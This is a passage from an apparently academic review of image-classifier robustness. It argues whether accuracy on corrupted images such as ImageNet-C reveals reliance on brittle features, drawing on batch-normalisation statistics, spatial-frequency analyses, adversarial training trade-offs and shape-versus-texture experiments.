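Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 23 points and lowered it on fog by nearly 18. The noise result suggests that the adversarially trained network relies less on brittle features than the standard one does, while the fog result suggests that it relies on them more. These conclusions cannot both be right if the two corruptions remove the same brittle features. The next section explains this pattern by how fine the image detail is that each corruption affects.

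Corruption accuracy is still useful for checking attack results. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to resist attacks only because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test needs no gradients, so masking cannot distort its results in this way.

### Normalisation statistics as a rival cause

Premise 2 attributes the lost accuracy to lost features. Many image networks have another fault that also lowers accuracy on corrupted images, and it lies in a routine step called batch normalisation. Each layer of such a network contains channels, and each channel holds the responses of one learned filter across the image. Batch normalisation rescales the values $z$ in a channel before passing them on:

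$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which the network estimates during training and stores. Later layers depend on receiving values with a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one. A corruption can shift or shrink all the values in a channel, so that the stored mean and standard deviation no longer match them.

Suppose a channel gives 12 for cats and 8 for dogs. The stored mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation produces +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Fog then lowers the raw values to 7 and 5. Normalising these with the stored statistics gives −1.5 and −2.5, so a classifier that relies on the sign will label every cat as a dog, even though the channel still separates the animals perfectly. Recomputing the statistics from a balanced set of foggy pictures gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation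 of 1, which restores +1 and −1.

Under fog, this feature's average product with the label falls from 1 to 0.5. It stays above zero, so the feature is not brittle by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Accuracy still falls from 100% to 50%, entirely because of the stored statistics.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how much accuracy this repair recovers in real networks. They replaced the stored statistics with ones computed from corrupted images. The procedure uses no labels and leaves all the learned weights unchanged, so the network cannot learn new features. When only a few corrupted images are available, they blend the old and new statistics:

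$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The mean $\mu_s$ comes from the training data and $\mu_t$ from $n$ corrupted images. $N$ sets the weight of the training data when the two means are blended, and the variances are blended in the same way.

Re-estimating batch normalization statistics on all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2. Using only eight images raised accuracy to 48.6%, and using a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4. All 25 standard ImageNet networks in the study improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported a significant gain from the same method.

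Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the networks rely on are still present in the corrupted images. Their results support this for part of the loss. Giving each channel a new mean and standard deviation recovers 11.5 of the 37 points that ResNet-50 loses, or just under a third. The rest may reflect destroyed features, or distortions that this repair cannot correct.

The repair also changes comparisons between networks, which are the usual basis for inferring which features a network relies on. The table gives mCE, so lower numbers are better.

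| Network | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarially chosen noise | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained with AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7 | 51.6 |

AugMix trains a network on blends of several altered copies of each image. With stored statistics, the AugMix network looks less robust than the one trained on adversarially chosen noise, but recomputing the statistics reverses the order. Training on Instagram images gives ResNeXt-101 an advantage of 14.9 points with stored statistics and 5.1 with recomputed ones. About two-thirds of the 14.9-point advantage therefore reflects better-fitting statistics and is not evidence that the network relies less on brittle features.

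Removing batch normalisation does not solve the problem. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image alone, and with Fixup, which needs no normalisation. These networks had mCEs of 72.4 and 72.0, better than the network using batch normalisation with stored statistics but much worse than the same network with recomputed ones. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruptions also shift the internal values of networks without batch normalisation, but that the weights absorb the mismatch, which makes it harder to correct.

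The method worked poorly on two collections of difficult, uncorrupted photographs. On ImageNet-A, which consists of images that standard networks misclassify, the error stayed above 99%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. Schneider and colleagues infer that the main problem on these datasets is the learned features, but one of their control experiments weakens this inference. When they shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method had worked on these same kinds of corrupted images before, so the useful features were still present. It needs many images with the same shift, so its failure does not prove that features are missing.

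JPEG compression can also lower accuracy without visibly removing anything from the object. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. A person can hardly see the difference. The network had probably adapted to the exact form of the noise in its training data, so this case also bears on premise 3.

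### Stability inside the network

Two papers from 2026 look for the features that corruptions disturb by measuring values inside the network. *Suppress and Diversify* averages its measure of distance, the change in a feature relative to the change in the image, over $N$ images. This gives each channel $P$ an instability score for a corruption $h$:

$$\bar{D}(P,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert P(x_i) - P(h(x_i))\rVert}{\lVert x_i - h(x_i)\rVert}$$

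*Suppress and Diversify* found that a trained ResNet-18 had a high proportion of stable features in its first layers and progressively fewer in deeper ones, for all the corruption types examined. This finding cannot distinguish between the rival explanations of lost accuracy, because both a harmless shift in a channel's mean and the destruction of useful information raise the score.

An intervention provides more direct evidence. The researchers divided the channels in the first stage of ResNet-18 into a more stable half and a less stable half, and set one half to zero. They trained a new linear classifier on the altered network's final outputs for clean images, then measured the gap between its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Networks that kept the more stable half had a smaller gap for all 15 corruptions. The same held when they attached the classifier to earlier layers.

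Setting channels to zero removes information, so the experiment measures more than sensitivity. But it does not measure how much the original network relied on the unstable channels, because the new linear classifier can use the remaining information differently from the old one. Its accuracy shows what is possible with the remaining channels. A test of reliance would keep every weight fixed, exchange the unstable channels' values between images, and record the loss of clean accuracy. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy is also ambiguous on its own. A network that falls from 60% on clean images to 40% on corrupted ones has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 20% to 10% has a gap of 10, even though the second network is less accurate on both.

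The same paper proposes a training method that keeps the more stable half of the early filters, replaces the others with flipped and shuffled copies of the stable ones, and trains the rest of the network around them. In one test, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 34.8%. A network can therefore classify clean images almost as accurately without its less stable early filters. The original network may still have relied on those filters, because the later layers of the new network could have learned a substitute during training.

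Some of the same researchers followed this instability through training in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They compared a ResNet-18's internal values for clean and corrupted images at successive stages. In the first layers, the two sets of values were most alike early in training and then drifted apart. AugMix and two other training methods reduced the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, and almost all of that reduction occurred in the deeper layers.

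To test whether the early state was useful, Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and kept training the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. When they waited until later in training, reset the first layers to an earlier state, and then changed them only slowly, accuracy was 43.1%.

These gains fit premise 2 if the first layers pick up brittle features late in training, but they also fit the rival view that the first layers come to distort information the network could still use. The deeper layers kept learning in both experiments, so the features changed along with the early processing. Recomputing the normalisation statistics separates the two explanations better because it changes no learned weights.

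*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable the outputs of six large networks are. Four belong to OpenAI's CLIP family, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and two to Meta's DINO v2 family, trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Each network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification. For each image, Liu and colleagues applied one of nine common changes, such as blur or JPEG compression, at several strengths, scaled the resulting embeddings to length one, and found the smallest ball that contained them. The ball's radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

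The ranking of networks depended on the type of corruption. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for a DINO v2 network and 0.084 for a CLIP network of the same design and size. Under defocus blur, the order reversed, with 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

Larger movements were associated with lower accuracy. The accuracy of a CLIP classifier that matched images to ImageNet class names fell from 68.4% on clean images to 59.0% under glass blur, but only to 67.3% under contrast changes. Across images, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, and a line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half well.

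The radius measures sensitivity. Its link with accuracy shows that the movement often affects the label, but not which features moved or whether they helped with clean images. A large weight on a useless input, like the one in classifier B, would also produce large movements and many errors.

Liu and colleagues' last experiment suggests that some of the embeddings' movement was unnecessary. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on 20,000 ImageNet images to give each image and its JPEG-compressed version similar embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of clean images close to their original values. The radius under JPEG compression fell, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The network could therefore become less sensitive to JPEG compression without losing information needed for classification, although fine-tuning may also have replaced some brittle features with others that worked equally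 well.

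## Which features each corruption removes

The argument from corruption accuracy depends on corruptions destroying brittle features and sparing the others. Ford and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise but lowered it in fog. To explain such opposite effects, researchers sort corruptions by the scale of the image detail they disturb.

### Coarse and fine detail

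In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, brightness changes slowly from the sunny side of the lawn to the shaded side, and quickly from one hair of the coat to the next. Spatial frequency measures this difference. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of striped wave patterns, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, a wave with one cycle forms one broad light band and one broad dark band. A wave with 16 cycles alternates from each pixel to the next.

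*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) describes low frequencies as carrying overall structure and shape, and high frequencies as carrying local information such as edges. The division is not strict, because a sharp outline is a sum of waves of many frequencies. In ordinary photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the rest.

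A network can identify objects from either the lowest or the highest spatial frequencies alone. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but accuracy stayed above 30%. With only the highest left, people could barely see the remaining detail unless it was amplified, but accuracy was above 50%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

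Fine detail that people barely see therefore predicts the label, which makes it a natural candidate for a brittle feature. But these networks were trained only on such detail, so the experiment doesn't show how much a standard network uses it when the whole photograph is available.

### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies disturb an ordinary network, Yin and colleagues used a procedure called the Fourier heat map:

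1. Choose one wave pattern and scale it to a fixed size.
2. Add it to every test image, or subtract it, choosing at random. Treat each colour channel separately.
3. Record the percentage of images that the network now gets wrong.
4. Mark that error rate as a colour on a map, at the point that stands for the wave's frequency and direction. Low frequencies go in the centre.
5. Repeat for every wave.

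In symbols, the altered image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of size one with frequency $i$ in one direction and $j$ in the other, $r$ is +1 or −1, and $v$ is the chosen size. Size here means the $\ell_2$ norm. For CIFAR-10 the researchers set $v$ to 4. In one colour channel of 32 by 32 pixels, a wave of that size changes a typical pixel by 4/√1024, or 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1.

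The standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but slightly widened the range of low frequencies that caused errors. In a second test, with random noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. On ImageNet, noise training also helped at high frequencies and hurt at low ones.

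The heat map measures sensitivity, not reliance. The added wave leaves the photograph's original content in place, so a network may react to the wave without relying on any information at that frequency, just as classifier B reacted to its meaningless input.

*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies heat maps to CIFAR-10 networks in which most weights are zero, and finds that its training method reduces the average damage across frequencies. It leaves a systematic check on larger images to future work.

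### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

Corruptions also differ in which spatial frequencies they alter. Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and measured the strength of the difference at each frequency. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but it overwhelms fine detail first because photographs contain little energy at high frequencies. Many kinds of blur also mainly alter fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

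In the case of contrast, a line of algebra shows why. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's mean $\bar{x}$ by the same factor $a$, so

$$c(x) - x = -(1-a)(x - \bar{x})$$

The frequency profile of the difference between a corrupted image and the original shows where the corruption changes the image most, which is not always where it destroys information. Lowering contrast, for example, weakens fine detail and coarse structure by exactly the same factor. But the difference it produces is a faint negative of the photograph, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, which is mostly low.

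Stronger evidence comes from networks with a permanent filter in front that blocks certain frequencies. The table gives ResNet-50's percent accuracy on part of ImageNet-C, averaged over severity levels. The researchers applied the corruptions directly, without saving the images as JPEG files.

| Images | Standard | Noise training | High frequencies filtered out | Lowest frequencies filtered out |
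|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

A network that never receives high frequencies is more accurate under noise, blur and pixelation but much less accurate in fog. Filtering out the lowest frequencies has the reverse effect, and raises accuracy in fog by more than seven points while slightly lowering accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter lowered accuracy under every corruption, but by far less in fog (90.0% to 88.1%) than under shot noise (67.7% to 53.7%).

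High accuracy under noise suggests that a network depends little on faint fine detail, as the argument requires, but high accuracy in fog can come from depending on fine detail more. Because the 15 corruptions remove different classes of features, high accuracy on some can support the opposite conclusion from high accuracy on others.

### One set of cues for another

Ford and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest contrast loss, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. Some papers mistakenly cite the contrast figures as results for fog.

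Falls of this size could suggest that adversarially trained networks are not generally robust, and that the training merely exchanges one set of superficial cues for another. Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this in their reply. They agree that small pixel changes are only a tiny part of what a classifier should withstand, and that studying other changes will probably uncover more brittle features. They welcome the finding that networks can classify from fine detail alone, because it is another example of a useful feature that people would not recognise. They add that most researchers had blamed sensitivity to noise on flaws that better networks would not have, rather than on useful features.

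A feature is brittle only relative to a set of changes, so there is less disagreement here than there seems to be. A coarse pattern of light and dark can withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still disappear in fog. Adversarial training can reduce reliance on features that are brittle under small pixel changes while increasing reliance on features that are brittle under fog. The word "superficial" also implies that the coarse patterns do not belong to the object, and accuracy in fog cannot show whether that is true.

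### Does attack accuracy bring corruption accuracy with it?

If accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy on adversarial examples depended on the same brittle features, they should rise and fall together. Ford and colleagues expected this, but later experiments gave conflicting results, partly because they used different datasets and different budgets for adversarial training.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. They scored robustness to each perturbation as the accuracy on altured images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. They chose their own set of ten perturbations because they thought ImageNet-C had too many kinds of noise and blur and left out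 rotations, shifts and occlusions.

Training a network on all ten perturbations raised the mean score from 0.85 to 0.97. Under projected gradient descent, this network scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on common perturbations and still have almost no resistance to attack. However, this network was trained on the same perturbations used to test it, so premise 3 fails here as well.

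The evidence for independence is weaker in the other direction. Three of the four adversarially trained networks had the same mean score as the standard one, 0.85, and the fourth had 0.84. But adversarial training strongly changed the scores for individual corruptions, and these changes happened to cancel in the mean. In the network trained against projected gradient descent, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 for brightness.

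The effects did not cancel on the full ImageNet dataset. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested published adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The table shows some of the ResNet-50 results, in percent.

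| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Fog and contrast account for nearly half of the total loss. The drop in accuracy under Gaussian noise is harder to explain by frequency, since adversarial training had helped against noise on CIFAR-10. Lower clean accuracy, about 60% instead of 75%, explains part of the drop, but accuracy under noise also fell as a fraction of clean accuracy.

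Training on noise worked better than adversarial training on this benchmark. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise on half of the training images, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose to 49.4%. Three of the benchmark's corruptions are themselves types of noise, but accuracy on the other twelve also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Under a very weak attack, with a limit of 0.001 per pixel, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1%. The adversarially trained network reached 58.5% under the same attack but did worst of the three networks on corruptions.

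Much of the conflict over whether adversarial training helps or harms corruption accuracy comes from the perturbation budget. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used published networks without adjusting the budget. When they varied it on CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 per pixel and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. They attribute the drop at 8/255 to the larger budget reducing accuracy on clean images.

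Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget helps against corruptions in general, but it does not remove the trade-off. Even on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy in fog and under reduced contrast. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Kireev and colleagues also found that noise training can fail for reasons that have little to do with features. A network trained only on noisy images had its lowest loss at almost exactly the training noise level, and did worse on images with *less* noise. Leaving half of the training images clean raised corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 85.0%. Two networks trained with noise can therefore differ by several points in corruption accuracy because one has adapted to a particular noise level.

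Each of these studies compares a few networks. The section "Shape and texture: a test of the inference" covers correlations across 48 networks.

### Where frequency stops explaining

Yin and colleagues found an exception to their own account. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. Matching the strength of each wave does not reproduce how the waves combine into patches of mist. The researchers also suspect that, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies, a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse structure.

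In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) object that low-frequency training does work, because networks they trained against low-frequency attacks resisted other low-frequency attacks. The two results are compatible, because a network can resist perturbations in a frequency band without recognising objects in fog, as the network trained on fog-like noise did.

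Their other finding limits the theory more seriously. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, attacks act mainly through high frequencies, and adversarial training moves them towards low ones. On ImageNet, they act mainly through low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet. This difference may help explain why adversarial training improves corruption accuracy much less on ImageNet, where networks have less dependence on high frequencies to correct.

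Newer work also finds a difference between datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on a standard ImageNet network use high frequencies less than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart, although the ImageNet attacks still use middle frequencies heavily. Krishnamachari and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each wave instead of each pixel. The result varied with the dataset, the training method and the network design.

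*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct counterexample to the idea that corruptions expose brittle detail. The researchers trained networks to classify images without a central object, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Fine patterns are the better guide to the label in these images, but most of the networks' accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequency bands, which the researchers associate with shading and camera effects. They found this by removing one band at a time from the test images. The mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, while Gaussian blur had little effect.

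Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on clean images and up to 40% in fog. On these tasks, a network is robust to blur because it relies on spurious features that blur leaves intact instead of the fine patterns it should use.

Accuracy under attack does not follow from frequency either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained so that their penultimate layers resembled recordings of human brain activity, which makes them harder to attack than standard networks. Across these networks and their controls, resistance to attack had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of the attack's energy at 28 to 56 cycles per image, a band important for human recognition, and of 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles.

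The researchers then tried to produce the resistance directly. They scrambled every frequency outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, leaving usable structure only in that band. The networks shifted towards the chosen frequencies. Favouring the middle band made them easier to attack, and favouring low frequencies helped only modestly, although the shift was much larger than in the brain-guided networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency profile is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks resistant.

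A frequency band contains many features, some brittle and some not, so studying bands only approximates studying features. According to *Suppress and Diversify*, no earlier work had explicitly modelled robust and non-robust features to explain corruption robustness.

### Averages and profiles

A single average can conceal large changes, and different averages can even rank the same networks differently. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training raised mean accuracy over the corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%, which is an improvement. It also raised the mean corruption error from 100 to 108, which is a deterioration. (They divided errors by those of the standard network instead of AlexNet's.)

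A claim that one network is "more robust to corruptions" depends on whether the researcher measures changes in error in points or as ratios, and both calculations are valid. For example, the error under shot noise fell by 15 points, from 32.3% to 17.3%, and the error in fog rose by about 17 points, from 10.0% to 27.4%. In points, the changes almost cancel. As ratios, they are 0.53 and 2.73, with a mean of 1.63, because the standard network made so few errors in fog.

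The problem persists in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), which trains a network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. Overall corruption accuracy rose by 0.27%, with clear benefits for pixelated images, but accuracy on noisy images fell by 1.91%. The small overall gain obscures these opposing changes. The loss under noise is also unexpected on the frequency account, which predicts that a network trained to rely less on fine detail should handle noise better.

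A profile, which lists accuracy for each corruption type, keeps such changes visible. Gains under noise, blur and pixelation together with losses in fog and low contrast suggest a shift from fine detail towards coarse structure. This interpretation needs checking with other measurements because a profile reflects several causes. For example, mismatched normalisation statistics may account for some of the accuracy lost in fog and low contrast.

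One network ranks above another under every choice of average only if it does better on every type of corruption. AutoAugment, which trains a network on a mixture of image transformations selected for clean accuracy, comes close to doing so against standard training. Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that overlap with the test, and on CIFAR-10 the method still beat standard training on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation. However, the heat map showed that the AutoAugment network was more easily disturbed than the standard one at some frequencies.

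## Shape and texture: a test of the inference

The best-known use of the argument from corruption accuracy concerns shape and texture. Noise easily spoils the wrinkled pattern of an elephant's skin but leaves the animal's outline visible, so texture seems brittle and shape robust. On this reasoning, a network that stays accurate on corrupted images probably recognises objects by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued for this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using a test of how far a network classifies by shape and a training set that makes it do so more. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters all over an image.

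### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. Networks recognised them much less often than people did. But the networks may have failed because such pictures look unlike any photograph in their training data. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

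The study used 16 everyday categories, with ten photographs of objects and three pictures of textures for each. The texture pictures showed patches of skin or fur for animals, and typically many copies crowded together for manufactured objects, such as a wall of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. Objects and textures were then merged by a procedure called style transfer, producing images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The procedure adjusts the pixels of an image until a network's responses to it match the layout of the object and the overall statistics of the texture.

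The full set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. Pairings of a category with itself contain no conflict, so the analysis leaves them out. If a network gives the label of the shape $n_s$ times and the label of the texture $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue, so a network whose answers match the shape in 20 images out of 100 and the texture in 60 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25%.

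Ten people saw each image for 0.2 seconds and had a shape bias of 95.9%. The shape bias was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

### Training on stylised photographs

To make networks use shape, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the shapes mostly survive but the texture no longer predicts the label. They confirmed this with a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of stylised ones.

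Training ResNet-50 on the stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on stylised and ordinary images together, and then trained a copy of that network further on ordinary images alone. They tested all four networks on ImageNet-C and also tested each as the basis of an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later measured the shape bias of all four. In the table, a lower mCE and a higher detection score are better.

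| Training images | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 81 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | about 33 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | about 20 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains in the last two rows to the use of shape, because all sorts of noise distort textures while shapes stay relatively stable. This interpretation remains influential, and *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* cites these results to support training for shape as a way to improve corruption robustness.

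However, the gains do not increase with shape bias. The network with by far the strongest shape bias has a slightly worse mCE than the standard network and the same detection score. The best detector has about the same shape bias as the standard network.

The stylised-only network also did better on some corruptions and worse on others. Its Corruption Error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise and from 71.4 to 63.6 for contrast, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 76.8 to 89.3 for JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that it handles blur badly because paintings add fine detail and the network relies on sharp edges.

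A defender of the shape explanation could reply that this network has a clean accuracy 16 points lower to begin with. In Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, it keeps 0.66 of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 0.54 for the standard network and 0.63 for the one trained on both kinds of image. By this measure, it is the most robust of the four networks. A fair test would compare networks with equal clean accuracy.

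### Separating shape from style

Stylising a photograph removes its usual texture, but it also shows the network many different colours and surfaces. That variety could improve corruption accuracy on its own, whatever cue the network uses. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation separately from shape bias in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*

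They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using several kinds of altered image. Edge maps are white line drawings on black that another network extracts from the photographs, so they keep shape but contain no texture. Stylised edge maps are the same drawings repainted in the style of paintings. A blend averages a stylised edge map and the original photograph, so it contains shape, style variation and natural texture.

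Each network trained first on altered images, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs, and reached a clean accuracy of about 87%. The networks used group normalisation, so mismatched batch statistics cannot explain the differences between them. The table gives their decisions on 100 cue-conflict images and their mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
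|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training that increased the use of shape did not always make networks more robust, as it should have if using shape caused robustness. Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape decisions but lowered corruption accuracy by almost three points. Adding painted styles to the same edges raised corruption accuracy by about ten points. Of the five altered training sets, the blend produced the highest corruption accuracy and the fewest shape decisions.

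Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by the number of shape decisions, which puts the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order, because the edge-map network also makes more texture decisions. Their argument holds under either measure, because training on edge maps greatly increases the use of shape without improving corruption accuracy, and training on the blend gives higher corruption accuracy than training on stylised photographs, with less use of shape.

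Several further results point to style variation as the cause. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings. In DenseNet-121, a different network design, blending photographs with plain edges raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 62.7% to 65.0%, while blending them with stylised edges raised it to 79.0%. On 200 classes, a network trained on edges and then on stylised photographs made more shape decisions than one trained on stylised photographs alone (337 against 273 out of 880) but was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%).

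Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising images is a strong form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set. It seems to help most when the stylised images vary widely but still resemble photographs. The experiment does not rule out every benefit of shape. Noise may easily disrupt a network that relies on thin lines, but a network that used shape in another way might do better.

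The researchers also kept a standard network's filters fixed and tuned only the scale and shift in each normalisation layer. Tuning on blurred training images raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Tuning on stylised images raised the number of shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400. The tuning used labelled examples of the test condition, so the scores do not measure robustness to unfamiliar images. But they show that shape bias can double without any new filters, which means the standard network already computed information about shape but gave it little weight.

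### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for the same link in a much larger set of 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. The training methods include data augmentation, adversarial training with various budgets, newer training recipes and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves with the same image processing, because even small differences in how JPEG files are decoded can distort comparisons.

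They sorted the tests into four groups:

- ordinary photographs, from the ImageNet test set, a newer version of it and a relabelled one
- robustness tests, consisting of two sets of corruptions and a set of naturally difficult photographs
- concept tests, with sketches, cartoons, paintings and stylised photographs
- attacks by projected gradient descent, with a limit of 0.5/255 per pixel

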